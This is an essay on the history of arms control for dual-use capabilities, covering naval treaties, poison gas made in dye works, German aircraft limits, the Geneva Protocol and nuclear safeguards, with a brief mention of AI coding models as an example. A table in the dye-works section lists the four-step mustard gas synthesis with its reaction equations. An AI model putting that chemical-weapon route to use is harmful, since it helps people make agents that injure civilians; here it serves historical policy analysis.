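# Arms control for military capabilities that arise from civilian research and industry

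## Weapons built on purpose and weapons that come from civilian work

Arms control is agreement between states to limit the development, possession or use of a military capability. Much of it concerns weapons that governments order, such as battleships, landmines and missiles. It also covers military capabilities that arise from advances in civilian industry or research. Dye factories gave states the means to make poison gas, nuclear power programmes can produce material for bombs, and AI models that companies train to write code gain some ability to break into computers. Governments have tried to restrict these capabilities since 1919 through treaties, inspections, export licences and limits on research.

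The theory of arms control is younger than the practice. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin treated it as an enlargement of military strategy. Enemies still share an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants, spending less on the competition, and limiting the violence if war comes. The analyst Michael Krepon collected this and other early definitions in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), including a shorter one by Robert Bowie that covers any agreement among several powers "to regulate some aspect of their military capability or potential". The word "potential" matters here because a country with a large chemical industry but no chemical arsenal could have one fairly soon, and its neighbours know that.

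Technology of this kind is usually called dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses. According to EUR-Lex's summary, *dual use export controls*, European Union law applies the label to software and know-how as well as to goods. *Double-edged tech*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, takes a similar definition from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among 42 countries. It also cites a wider definition from a US regulation on pathogen research, which covers work that might affect public health, crops or the environment.

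The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe observe in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that almost all technology is dual-use to some degree, and that every modern arms control agreement has limited something with at least a little civilian value. The term "dual-use" also covers both military technology that finds civilian uses and civilian technology that finds military ones. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens, in *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation* (2026), give the examples of the microwave oven, which came out of wartime radar, and a technique for spraying a bacterium on gypsy moths that might also spray anthrax. Only the spraying technique is a by-product capability, meaning a military capability that civilian research or industry yields without anyone setting out to build a weapon.

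A purpose-built arm is an object designed and made as a weapon. The philosopher of science Forge similarly distinguishes purpose-built from improvised weapons, though a by-product capability need not be an object at all. The line between purpose-built arms and by-products is not always sharp. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens describe civilian and defence applications of quantum computing as arriving together, and the US defence research agency DARPA has funded quantum research since the 1990s, so whether a military quantum computer would be a by-product is a matter of degree.

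### The battleship

The battleships that five naval powers agreed to limit at Washington in February 1922 are an extreme example of weapons built on purpose rather than derived from civilian work. The UK Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924) capped the total replacement tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) at 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun of more than 16 inches in calibre. The negotiators needed only two numbers to define a capital ship as a warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried a gun above 8 inches.

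Vaynman and Volpe point out that warships had large guns, heavy armour and advanced propulsion, which merchant ships lacked, and that shipyards often custom-built them. An intelligence service could therefore tell what sort of ship a yard was building. Armour helped to identify a warship, although the treaty did not limit the armour of new ships and only restricted changes to old ones.

The treaty provided for no inspectors. Each government promised instead to tell the others when it laid a keel, and to report the new ship's displacement, waterline length, beam and mean draught. Those figures permit a rough check, because a floating hull displaces its own weight of water:

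displacement in tons = length × beam × draught × block coefficient ÷ 35

The dimensions are in feet, and 35 is the number of cubic feet of seawater in a ton of 2,240 pounds. The block coefficient is the share of an enclosing box that the underwater hull fills. A hull 700 feet long and 106 feet wide that draws 30 feet, with a coefficient of 0.55, displaces almost exactly 35,000 tons. An error of one foot in the draught changes the result by more than a thousand tons. The treaty's "standard displacement" also excluded fuel, so an observer watching a fuelled ship had to guess how much to subtract.

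A navy could therefore cheat by a little, and perhaps by more. In March 1937, after the treaty had lapsed, a press survey in the U.S. Naval Institute's *United States* (1937) carried persistent reports from Washington naval circles that Japan planned one or two ships of 45,000 tons with 18-inch guns. The Japanese press denied it. The reports were right about the guns, but the ships Japan built, *Yamato* and *Musashi*, were much heavier than 45,000 tons.

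Shipbuilders lost orders, but no civilian trade depended on any of these ships. The initial American disposal list had 28 capital ships, 13 of them unfinished.

Civilian shipping was a minor part of the treaty. A merchant ship can carry guns, so the five governments agreed to make no peacetime preparations for arming merchant ships, beyond stiffening their decks for guns of up to 6 inches. They also exempted vessels such as troop transports from one of the size limits, provided they were "not specifically built as fighting ships", which was a workable test for a navy in 1922.

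### Three kinds of by-product

The test fails for by-products, and it fails in three different ways.

Some civilian products can themselves be used as weapons. *Ethical prompting*, a paper on dual-use AI systems, gives the example of ammonium nitrate, which is both a fertiliser and an ingredient of explosives. A treaty can easily name the substance, but restricting it is hard because farmers need it by the tonne.

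Sometimes the product is harmless, but the plant or material used to make it is dangerous. Vaynman and Volpe note that a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for a bomb. An agreement can provide for inspecting the plant and counting the material, but the owner has a legitimate reason to have both.

Sometimes a general improvement in civilian ability also creates a military one. A company that trains an AI model to write and repair software gets a model that is also better at finding the flaws that attackers exploit. The Centre for Future Generations lists sophisticated cyberattacks among the military uses that growing general ability may open up. No separate product or plant does the harm, so negotiators would have to limit the ability as a whole, something that goes into making it, or what people do with it.

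### What an agreement can restrict

States can restrict a military capability at several stages, from research to use in battle. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) summarises the Chemical Weapons Convention as banning members from developing, producing, stockpiling, transferring or using chemical weapons, all of which come after research. The table compares the Washington treaty with a hypothetical agreement on ammonium nitrate to show what is lost under each restriction when the capability also has civilian uses.

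| What states restrict | Battleships, 1922 | Ammonium nitrate |
|---|---|---|
| Research | No limit, but a promise to confer after eight years about technical developments | Chemists lose findings whose uses nobody can yet foresee |
| Production | Ceilings on tonnage and guns, and a ten-year pause in most new building | Farmers get less fertiliser, or factories work under permits and inspection |
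| Possession | Governments scrap named ships | Farmers and quarries surrender their stocks or account for them |
| Transfer | No sale or gift of warships to foreign navies | Importing countries wait for a licence or go without |
| Use | Almost no limit | Civilians lose nearly nothing, since the ban applies only to war |

The choice among these was largely a matter of naval bargaining for battleships, but for fertiliser it determines who outside the armed forces bears the burden. A ban on use in war burdens civilians least, but it leaves all the fertiliser in place. Only the government's promise and its fear of retaliation then keep it from using the fertiliser to make bombs.

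Limits on production and possession apply to the capability itself, so they also restrict civilian users such as farmers. Limits on transfer shift the burden to buyers in countries that the exporters distrust. Exporters must apply for licences, and the licensing state needs a list of what to control. This system suits machine tools better than information. The Centre for Future Generations notes that the Wassenaar and EU rules cover software for developing weapons but exclude software that is generally available to the public.

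Restrictions on research are attractive because they act before a capability exists, but what they sacrifice is the hardest to estimate because nobody yet knows what else the work would have led to. Security policy has nonetheless moved in this direction. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, a paper on synthetic biology, describes a shift of concern in recent years from technologies to research itself, and illustrates it with an influential American report of 2004.

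### Checking that others comply

A restriction is of little use to a state that cannot tell whether its rivals are complying. Verification is how one party judges whether another is keeping an agreement. It may rely on satellites and spies, exchanges of figures like those under the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, or on-site inspections.

Bans on military by-products of civilian work run into the detection problem, which is the difficulty of seeing a violation when forbidden and permitted activity look alike. For example, a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Vaynman and Volpe recount that when American and Soviet negotiators discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, the Soviets repeatedly asked to include the US Space Shuttle. The Americans refused because they regarded the shuttle as a civilian craft, but they struggled to find a way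 for the Soviets to verify this. The difficulty of detection depends on a technology's distinguishability, which is how easily an observer can tell its military use from its civilian use.

Closer inspection is the obvious remedy, but it creates the disclosure problem, which is the risk that an inspection reveals military or commercial secrets the agreement does not cover. Vaynman and Volpe give the example of inspectors who visit a civilian drone factory to confirm that it is not making armed drones. The inspectors might also learn how the firm designs its power systems, which would interest a foreign competitor, and how many military drones the country could produce in a war. This risk grows with integration, which is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology.

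Measures that make violations easier to detect also tend to expose more of a state's other work. The parties to the 1922 naval treaty avoided this tradeoff because battleships looked so different from freighters that nobody needed to send inspectors into shipyards, where they would also have seen other naval vessels and commercial ships.

### Latency and breakout

Even perfect verification shows only what a state has done so far. Latency is a state's ability to build a weapon from its civilian programmes. Having this ability breaks no promise and need not reflect any intention to use it. A government may build the same plant whether it wants cheap electricity or a bomb in ten years' time.

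Other states worry about latency because of what it makes possible. Breakout is a move from permitted activity to the forbidden capability, fast enough to outrun a response. Whether it succeeds depends on three lengths of time:

time to convert < time for others to notice + time for them to respond

If the inequality holds, the state that breaks out has its weapon before anyone can stop it or match it. The inequality would rarely hold for battleships. The treaty's building schedules allowed three years from keel to completion, so a rival that noticed a forbidden ship in its first year of construction would have had about two years left to protest or lay down ships of its own. Withdrawal was also slow, since a government had to give two years' notice. Converting merchant ships was the quick way to get extra warships, so the negotiators forbade preparations for arming them.

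When a military capability is a by-product of civilian work, converting it to military use can take much less time. Fertiliser in a warehouse needs little further work to become a weapon, and a spacecraft that can already dock needs only a different command from the ground. Secrecy then matters less, because a state could act openly and still finish before anyone responded.

Closing a civilian industry would also remove the latent weapons capability that comes from it. This option did not exist for battleships, which had no civilian industry behind them. Closing the fertiliser or electric power industry would harm people who have nothing to do with weapons, and governments that want arms control usually want to keep these industries. Can states restrict such a capability without giving up the industry it comes from?

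## 1919 to 1934: dye works, poison gas and civil aircraft

The victors of the First World War faced this question in 1919, because most of Germany's poison gas had been made in dye works. Lefebure (1923), in *The Riddle of the Rhine*, put German dye output in 1913 at 135,000 of the world's 163,000 tons. A few large firms, nearly all on the Rhine and its tributaries, made most of it, and in 1916 they formed a single combine, the Interessen Gemeinschaft or I.G. Victor Lefebure had been a British gas officer and surveyed these factories after the Armistice. His book, first published in 1921, explains well how the factories made gas but is partisan about what should be done with them.

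### Gas from a dye works

A dye chemist turns simple chemicals into intermediates, and the intermediates into a dye. A works that makes hundreds of dyes in small lots needs vessels that its staff can switch between products, and the same vessels can make war gas. Some intermediates are themselves war gases. Phosgene, which damages the lungs, was used to make brilliant scarlet dyes for cotton. Two I.G. factories made it before the war and only had to expand. The one at Ludwigshafen reached a capacity of 600 tons a month.

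Mustard gas, an oily liquid that blisters the skin and lungs, was not a dye ingredient. But the I.G. had already mastered the early stages of its manufacture in order to make artificial indigo. Lefebure describes four steps:

| Step | Reaction | Plant |
|---|---|---|
| Heat alcohol over aluminium oxide to get ethylene | C₂H₅OH → C₂H₄ + H₂O | 12 units before the war, 72 by the Armistice |
| Pass ethylene into cold bleaching-powder solution to get chlorhydrin | C₂H₄ + HOCl → ClC₂H₄OH | 3 units before the war, 18 by the Armistice |
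| Add sodium sulphide to get thiodiglycol | 2 ClC₂H₄OH + Na₂S → S(C₂H₄OH)₂ + 2 NaCl | An existing building, hardly altered |
| Treat with hydrochloric acid to get mustard gas | S(C₂H₄OH)₂ + 2 HCl → S(C₂H₄Cl)₂ + 2 H₂O | 300 tons a month at Leverkusen |

Only the last step of the process yields a weapon. The new ethylene and chlorhydrin units, used in earlier steps, were copies of the peacetime ones, so the engineers had nothing to design or test.

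The British wanted mustard gas of their own from July 1917 and took more than a year to make it on a large scale. They lost five or six months trying to copy the German process without the experience of making indigo on which it was based. The French, who committed earlier to a shorter process, had their own mustard gas at the front by July 1918.

The American record complicates Lefebure's account. The leading American chemical firms showed little interest in gas contracts, so late in 1917 the US Army began building its own arsenal at Edgewood in Maryland. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, reports that by the end of the war the United States was making four times as much war gas as Germany. A country could therefore produce gas in bulk without a great dye industry. The dye works gave Germany a head start of months, which is what matters in a breakout.

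### The ban on German gas

Article 171 of the Treaty of Versailles barred Germany from manufacturing or importing poison gas, or any materials "specially intended" for making, storing or using it. According to Zanders, no earlier treaty had banned the manufacture and import of chemical weapons outright. The Allies did not apply the rule to themselves and kept their own stocks and plants.

The article did little about the works on the Rhine, because an indigo factory is not specially intended for making gas. Lefebure thought that other clauses, on surplus munitions plants, required the Allies to destroy the I.G.'s wartime extensions. He believed these extensions could still produce more than 3,000 tons of gas a month.

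In April 1919 the British had proposed stronger terms, under which Germany would hand over every chemical process it had used to make war materials, along with plant drawings, manufacturing instructions and research reports. President Woodrow Wilson refused because he suspected the Europeans of using the peace talks to acquire German trade secrets. A second British draft gave the Allies a right to inspect all the plants concerned. The negotiators dropped that provision, and Article 172 only required Germany to disclose within three months how it had made its explosives and gases. Without inspectors, the Allies could not be sure that the disclosure was complete.

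Inspection usually exposes secrets as a side effect, but obtaining them was much of the British plan's appeal, at least to the Allied chemical firms that campaigned for it. Wilson's suspicion of this motive helped defeat a measure that might have had some value as verification.

The ban also applied only in Germany. The Hamburg chemist Hugo Stoltzenberg helped Spain build a mustard gas plant in the 1920s, and the German army tested gas in the Soviet Union from 1928 to 1933.

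### Lefebure's remedy

Lefebure considered the Versailles ban worthless without some means of control, which he did not think possible. He argued that guns and tanks have special parts made in special factories, so inspectors have a fair chance of noticing if a country starts to make them in quantity. He saw nothing comparable in chemistry, where research cannot be supervised because even a chemist at the next bench may not know what a colleague is looking for. The discoverers of phosgene and mustard gas, in 1811 and 1860, were not looking for weapons.

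He then imagined a new gas that takes four steps to make. The first three look like the manufacture of a dye or a drug. A firm can stop there and store the product, or run the last step through closed vessels into a container that nobody sees. At Leverkusen, inspectors would have to check about twenty huge blocks, several of which might each be making a hundred compounds at once. When one official mission asked to see the plant for a photographic chemical, its guides replied that they had no special plant for it and made it in a building with many other products. Inspectors would need to run chemical tests at every stage and know the works as well as its own staff did, and they would learn its commercial secrets in the process. In any case, a government with a strong dye industry can wait until war begins to make gas.

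Lefebure ruled out closing the industry, which would mean giving up dyes and medicines. Instead, he wanted the Allied countries to build up their own dye industries, so that no state would again monopolize what he called a critical industry. He thought the monopoly had tempted Germany into using gas in 1915, since its generals could expect the Allies to be unable to reply for months. If several countries could reply quickly, a surprise attack would gain less and peacetime gas arsenals would matter less.

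Lefebure had joined the dye industry while writing the book, and he admitted that his remedy would benefit Germany's competitors. He answered that critics could complain of selfishness only if they first refuted his argument. That is logically fair, but readers still have reason to check how he chose his facts. His American publisher, the Chemical Foundation, held German dye patents that the US government had seized in the war. Zanders describes the foundation as a lobby that presented commercial interests as matters of national security.

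The argument about inspection holds up well whatever his motives, but the remedy is weaker. Spreading the industry gives more states the latent capability that one state had before, and it does nothing for countries too small or poor to have a dye industry. Governments did much of what he wanted, mostly for economic reasons. By his own figures, dye output outside Germany rose from 28,000 tons in 1913 to 86,000 in 1918, and Britain and the United States then sheltered their new factories behind import controls and tariffs. States still did not give up gas. Arms Control Law's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015) reports that the share of independent states with an offensive chemical programme was never higher than on the eve of the Second World War. Many governments feared a rival's near-monopoly more than the spread of gas, and some sold gas technology to weaker states for that reason.

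Redistribution also failed to prevent a new monopoly. In 1936 Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the I.G.'s successor company, discovered tabun, the first nerve agent, while looking for insecticides. The Allies had nothing like it. Germany did not use it in battle, probably partly because it feared Allied retaliation with other gases. Lefebure may therefore have been right about deterrence, even though spreading the dye industry had not brought disarmament.

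### Geneva, 1925

Diplomats had already faced the problem of distinguishing war gas from industrial chemicals. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921 and 1922, a subcommittee of gas experts concluded that nobody could restrict the manufacture of gases with a growing peacetime use. It advised the powers to ban gas attacks on cities and other large groups of civilians but allow them against armies and fleets. The American delegation overrode the experts and obtained a complete ban on the use of gas. The same treaty contained rules on submarines that France disliked, and France never ratified it.

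At the League of Nations, Lord Robert Cecil suggested asking scientists everywhere to publish their discoveries about poison gas, since a weapon that everyone understood would give nobody an advantage. The League's committee on intellectual cooperation replied that it knew of no way to persuade them.

Delegates from 44 states met in Geneva on 4 May 1925 to regulate the arms trade. Three days later the head of the American delegation, Theodore Burton, proposed that they also ban the export of gases "intended or designed" for war. He acknowledged that it would be difficult to distinguish war gases from industrial ones, and that a trade ban would deny gas to countries that had to import it while leaving countries that made their own free to arm. The Polish delegate, General Kazimierz Sosnkowski, asked for the same rule on bacteriological weapons. Hungary wanted gas masks and other means of defence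 exempted.

The conference first sent these proposals to its lawyers. The draft arms convention allowed governments to license exports of weapons that were legal to use in war, so the lawyers had to decide whether international law prohibited the use of gas. The Washington treaty was not in force, and the Treaty of Versailles banned gas only for the defeated powers. The lawyers could not agree, and on 20 May they returned four options without choosing among them.

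On 23 May the Americans narrowed their text to gases "exclusively designed or intended" for war, but the new wording did not help when the military committee discussed the text three days later. The committee had written opinions from chemists, physiologists and bacteriologists. According to Arms Control Law, Professor Mayer of the Collège de France told it that most war gases were common materials that industry used in large quantities, and that making them differed little from making medicines. Professor Zanetti of Columbia University added that owners could convert chemical factories to war production almost overnight, which made a chemically powerful neighbour frightening. The French delegate, Colonel Réquin, thought that a treaty might at best stop the export of certain gas-filled shells but could never stop the sale of the chemicals.

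Even a workable trade ban would have been unfair. The Brazilian delegate, Admiral de Souza e Silva, pointed out that export controls would put countries without a chemical industry at an enormous disadvantage. They could catch up only by starting to make gas, even though League members had promised to reduce armaments. The Turkish delegate argued that if some states prepared to use gas, others would have to import it. The Soviet Union, which alarmed its neighbours, had stayed away from the conference and would not be bound by anything agreed there.

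General de Marinis of Italy concluded, and most delegates agreed, that a ban on trade was worth little while the use of gas remained lawful, and that a ban on use therefore had to come first. On 27 May the committee reported that it was "practically impossible to discriminate" between industrial chemicals and those for war, and it proposed a special conference to prohibit chemical warfare altogether.

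Switzerland objected on 5 June that this would send the delegates home without a result. Burton replied that the more than forty states already present could sign the sentence on gas from the unratified Washington treaty. He added that President Coolidge would call his own conference if this one failed to act. Most speakers agreed. When the first draft left out bacteriological weapons, Sosnkowski urged the delegates on 8 June to add them, arguing that nobody could confine a released germ to the battlefield. Burton had no instructions on the subject but accepted the addition. The first delegates signed the Geneva Protocol on 17 June.

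Within six weeks, the conference had thus given up trying to control poison gas as a product and had instead adopted a protocol banning the use of gas and bacteriological methods in war. The protocol does not restrict research, manufacture, stockpiling or trade, so industry lost nothing. It needs no factory inspectors, because gas used on a battlefield tends to leave victims as evidence. But France, Britain and many others reserved the right to retaliate in kind, which turned the protocol into a promise not to use gas first and gave each of them a reason to keep a stock. Italy ratified the protocol in 1928, but in 1935 and 1936 it sprayed mustard gas on troops and villagers in Ethiopia, which could not retaliate in kind. The Chemical Weapons Convention later extended the ban to manufacture and possession, using a definition of chemical weapons that nobody in Geneva had come up with.

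### The aircraft rules of 1922

Civil aircraft raised the same worry. Lord Grey, a former British foreign secretary whom Lefebure quotes, observed that the fewer warships and fighting aircraft states kept, the more their merchant ships and airliners would count as potential weapons. Germany was the extreme case because the Treaty of Versailles allowed it no air force, so every German aircraft was legally civil.

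The treaty gave Germany three months to surrender its remaining military aircraft, and a commission of Allied officers supervised the work. Some Germans hid aircraft from the commission. Vocke (1981), in *Zulassung und Kennzeichnung der deutschen Zivilflugzeuge 1914-1934*, attributes this to national pride and love of flying, among other motives. The treaty also halted aircraft manufacture for six months, and the Allies extended the halt until they were satisfied that Germany had met its obligations. Their ambassadors in Paris accepted in February 1922 that it had (U.S. Department of State, *Section III.—Air clauses (Art. 198 to 202)*), and German firms could build civil aircraft again from 5 May.

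They could do so only within nine rules for telling civil from military aircraft. An aeroplane counted as military if any of these was true:

- it could climb above 4,000 metres
- it could fly faster than 170 kilometres an hour at 2,000 metres
- it could carry a useful load of more than 600 kilograms, crew included
- it carried more fuel than the rules allowed
- it could fly without a pilot, or had fittings suited to weapons.

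Rigid airships could hold no more than 30,000 cubic metres of gas. The Evening Post's *German Aircraft* (1922) relayed a French report that any machine beyond the limits would have to be destroyed, and that the Allies also planned controls on factories and their technical staff. Notes in the U.S. Department of State's *Aerial navigation (Art. 313 to 320)* show that the definition was settled slowly. The ambassadors approved seven of the nine rules in June 1921 and sent the other two to the Allied governments' Supreme Council. They informed Germany of all nine in May 1922, and the rules were to take effect that November.

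The rules were much easier to check than anything available for chemicals, because an inspector could time an aeroplane and weigh its load. But they did not identify bombers very well. The Gotha bombers that raided London in 1917 flew at only about 140 kilometres an hour, well within the speed limit, and usually carried 300 to 400 kilograms of bombs. A German airliner of 1922 with a crew of two would have had about 440 kilograms left for passengers and luggage, or for bombs. The limits on height and fuel, however, would have excluded a Gotha. The rules therefore did less to separate civil from military aircraft than to limit how useful a civil fleet could be for military purposes.

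That ceiling directly affected civil aviation. German manufacturers protested that no sharp line yet existed between civil and military aircraft, and that the rules favoured dangerous machines. They had an interest in saying so, but they were right about the danger. An aircraft with spare power can clear mountains and get out of a short field, and the same power makes it faster and lets it climb higher. The most striking loss was a four-engined, all-metal airliner that the Zeppelin works at Staaken had flown in 1920. It was far ahead of its time, able to carry up to 18 passengers at more than 200 kilometres an hour. The Allies had it broken up in 1922.

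Other designers went abroad, where the limits did not apply. Dornier built flying boats in Italy, and Junkers opened a factory near Moscow. From 1925 the German army also secretly trained pilots at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union. Within Germany, small aircraft did well. The aviation history association ADL describes a surge of sport flying in 1925, including a race around Germany for which the authorities reserved a hundred registration numbers. The rules may even have helped German airlines by forcing designers to make the most of modest engines, although nobody can say how the industry would have developed without the rules.

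Engines kept improving while the limits on German aircraft stayed the same. Germany asked for new limits in March 1924, and in June 1925 the Allies raised the maximum speed to 180 kilometres an hour and the maximum load to 900 kilograms, according to a government answer in Hansard's *German Aviation Restrictions*. A member of parliament immediately asked whether foreign aircraft would now be free to cross Germany. The treaty had given Allied aircraft free passage only until January 1923. Since then, the German government had refused passage to foreign aircraft that exceeded the limits imposed on its own, which gave it bargaining power because the refusals obstructed French and British routes to central Europe.

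In Paris in May 1926, the Allies agreed to drop the performance limits and Germany agreed to open its airspace. German regulations now forbade armour, gun mountings, remote control and military training for pilots, and required aircraft factories to have a licence. An aircraft as nimble as a fighter of the time still needed special permission. The rules now mostly restricted how an aircraft was equipped rather than how it performed. This burdened airlines less but made cheating easier, since a mechanic could add a bomb rack later.

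### The plan for international airlines

By 1930 airlines linked most of Europe's large cities, and the biggest airline was Germany's Luft Hansa. A League of Nations commission was by then preparing a general disarmament treaty. The League's *Draft Convention* (1930) would commit governments to limit their armaments and, so far as possible, reduce them. It placed few demands on civil aviation, mainly that states keep military features out of civil aircraft and publish how many of these aircraft they had.

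France proposed much stronger controls when the Disarmament Conference opened in Geneva in February 1932. Its war minister, André Tardieu, suggested placing large civil aircraft under international organisations and heavy bombers at the disposal of the League. Supporters argued that abolishing bombers, as many delegates hoped to do, would make Germany the strongest air power in Europe because it had the most airliners. Limits on performance had failed because they held back the industry, and inspectors would find nothing wrong with a genuine airliner. But if an international body owned the aircraft, hired crews from many countries and decided where to base them, the industry could grow freely without adding to any one nation's strength. Some supporters went further and wanted an international police force with its own aircraft. David Davies, a British politician whose trust in inspection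 Lefebure had criticised a decade earlier, founded a society in 1932 to campaign for one.

The objections were partly practical. A government could seize the airliners on its airfields on the first day of a war, whoever owned them, and a common owner would find it hard to spread the fleet so that no seizure mattered. Stanley Baldwin, the dominant figure in the British government, told parliament in November 1932 that civil aircraft were potential bombers and that nobody quite knew what international control meant. Specialists disagreed about how well an airliner would work as a bomber without bomb racks, sights and defensive guns. Scholars have since classified military and civil aircraft of the period as distinguishable, which suggests the fear was somewhat exaggerated.

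The political objections were harder to meet. The United States had a large domestic network that threatened no neighbour, and saw no reason to put it under international control. Britain wanted control of the air routes to its empire. Germany had no lawful air force, so Luft Hansa was the only aviation it had to lose, and it would not give up the airline while other countries kept their bombers. French motives were also mixed, since the plan would have restricted the German airline and created the international force that France had sought since 1919.

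In July 1932 the conference passed a resolution that envisaged abolishing bombing from the air if states agreed on measures to make the ban effective, including regulation of civil aircraft. Germany and the Soviet Union voted against it. The British draft treaty of March 1933 would have capped the largest air forces at 500 aircraft each and left a permanent commission to study the complete abolition of military aircraft, which was to depend on effective supervision of civil aviation. Britain also wanted to keep bombing for "police purposes in certain outlying regions", meaning its colonial frontiers.

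The powers would not scrap bombers without controls on airliners, which several of them would not accept, and France would not disarm without guarantees that Britain and the United States refused to give. Germany left the conference in October 1933, and the remaining delegates gave up serious negotiation in June 1934.

The Junkers Ju 52, a transport that became Luft Hansa's standard airliner, shows that the fear was partly justified. The new German air force adopted a bomber version in 1934 and used it in Spain in 1936, but it was too slow, and within a year or so aircraft designed as bombers were replacing it. An airliner could serve as a temporary bomber while a state built a real bomber force. This shortened the time Germany needed to rearm, though it fell well short of the knockout blow many people expected in 1932.

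### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Whom it bound | What it cost civilians | What remained possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid the defeated | Germany and its allies | Little, since the dye works stayed open | Conversion in wartime, and work abroad |
| Redistribute the industry | Nobody | Dearer dyes behind tariffs | Gas production in more countries |
| Set technical limits | German aircraft makers and airlines | Smaller, slower aircraft | Light bombing, and military training abroad |
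| Internationalise | Every state with large airliners | The loss of national airlines | Seizure when war broke out |
| Ban use only | Every state that ratified | Nothing | Everything short of use |

Only the aircraft rules limited a civilian industry's products closely enough to reduce their military value, and they lasted about four years. They depended on the weakness of one country, which recovered, and on numerical limits that became more burdensome as engines improved. They were also possible only because speed and height are properties of the aircraft itself. An inspector could not have determined by measuring a vat of thiodiglycol whether it would be made into mustard gas.

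The Geneva Protocol survived, and it required the least of governments. Its drafters had looked for a way to control the chemicals without harming the industry, found none, and left the chemicals uncontrolled. Internationalisation would also have spared the industry, but it would have removed it from national control. It was the most ambitious of the five ideas and the only one that nobody tried, because governments would have had to trust a common owner with something that all of them used and some feared.

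## 1946 to today: atomic energy and the control of bomb material

In 1946, fourteen years after France proposed internationalizing airlines, a group of Americans proposed the same for atomic energy. Nuclear power stations did not exist yet, but physicists expected them and knew they would run on the same materials as the bomb. A nuclear explosive needs either plutonium, which forms inside uranium reactors, or uranium-235, the isotope (variety) that makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium. Both are very hard to extract. Every nuclear weapon therefore needed a scarce ingredient that negotiators could try to control, which had not been true of poison gas.

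### International ownership, 1946

In January 1946 Dean Acheson, the US under-secretary of state, took charge of a committee on the international control of atomic energy. Five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power agency, developed most of the committee's ideas. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer, a consultant who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, supplied much of the technical argument.

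The consultants first considered and rejected a treaty that would ban the bomb, leave mines and plants to national governments, and send inspectors to check compliance. The work looked much the same whether it led to electricity or to bombs, so inspectors would have to judge intentions. Each government would also want to get as close to a bomb as the rules allowed, in case its rivals did. And able scientists would not want careers as inspectors, so the inspectors would soon know less than the engineers they were watching. Lefebure had raised a similar objection about dye works.

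The Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946 sorted nuclear work by how directly it led to a bomb. It classed uranium mining, the production of plutonium or concentrated uranium-235, and all work on explosives as dangerous. It proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own or lease the mines, run the plants and do any weapons research itself. Governments and companies could be licensed to do safe work, which included the medical use of radioactive isotopes, small research reactors, and power stations whose fuel was too weak for a bomb.

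The scheme made violations much easier to recognise. If only the Authority may run a plant that concentrates uranium-235, an inspector who finds another one has found a violation and does not have to prove what the plant is for. To guard against seizure, the weak point of the airline plan, the consultants wanted to spread the plants among countries. A government that seized those on its soil would then face others able to do the same, and it would still need time to turn the material into bombs.

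The consultants were too hopeful that bomb material could be made safe by "denaturing" it, which means mixing in other isotopes that are hard to remove. Denaturing works for uranium but not for plutonium. The United States exploded a device made with reactor-grade plutonium in 1962.

Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Truman, presented the plan to a new UN commission on 14 June 1946. He kept the Authority but added swift punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Governments would ban the bomb and destroy all stocks within three months, and discuss controls separately.

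Each side proposed an order of steps that favoured itself. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to reveal its uranium deposits and stop its own programme while the Americans still had bombs and knew how to make more. Under Gromyko's proposal, the Americans would give up their monopoly in exchange for a Soviet promise that nobody could check, because the country was closed. The commission approved Baruch's plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

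Acheson and Lilienthal blamed the plan's failure on Baruch's terms, especially the clause on the veto. Milder terms would probably have failed too. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, and it is hard to imagine him letting foreign managers run Soviet mines. American politicians were not ready either. In the summer of 1946, Congress passed a law that stopped officials from sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain.

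### A ban on weapons and a right to reactors

Secrecy did not stop Britain from testing a bomb in 1952. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace", under which the nuclear powers would give uranium to an international agency for civilian use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in Vienna in 1957. The plan to pool uranium achieved little, but the United States and the Soviet Union supplied research reactors to dozens of countries and trained people to run them. This spread the latent capability that the consultants of 1946 had wanted to keep out of national control. Suppliers usually asked for inspections in return, at first only of the reactor or fuel they had sold.

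The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, turned these arrangements into a general bargain. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. The other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices", and to accept inspection of all their nuclear material. In exchange, Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and the nuclear-weapon states promise to negotiate towards disarmament. A member can withdraw at three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.

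So governments adopted the system that Lilienthal's consultants had rejected, national plants under international inspection. The treaty does not mention enrichment, the process of raising the share of uranium-235. Iran and many other countries read Article IV as including a right to it. Successive American governments have denied that any specific right to enrich exists, because a country that enriches for its reactors has most of what it needs for a bomb.

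### Counting the material

Safeguards are the accounting and inspection that check that civilian material is not diverted to weapons. Each government declares its nuclear material and where it is. The operator of each plant keeps books, takes stock at intervals (usually about once a year) and reports the result. Inspectors then weigh containers, take samples and work out the material unaccounted for:

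unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The difference between a plant's recorded and measured material is never exactly zero, because scales are imperfect and some material sticks in the pipes. Inspectors check whether the difference is larger than measurement error would explain. This test is weak at a big plant. If a plant extracts 8,000 kg of plutonium a year from spent fuel and measures it to within 1%, the error can be as large as 80 kg, enough for several bombs.

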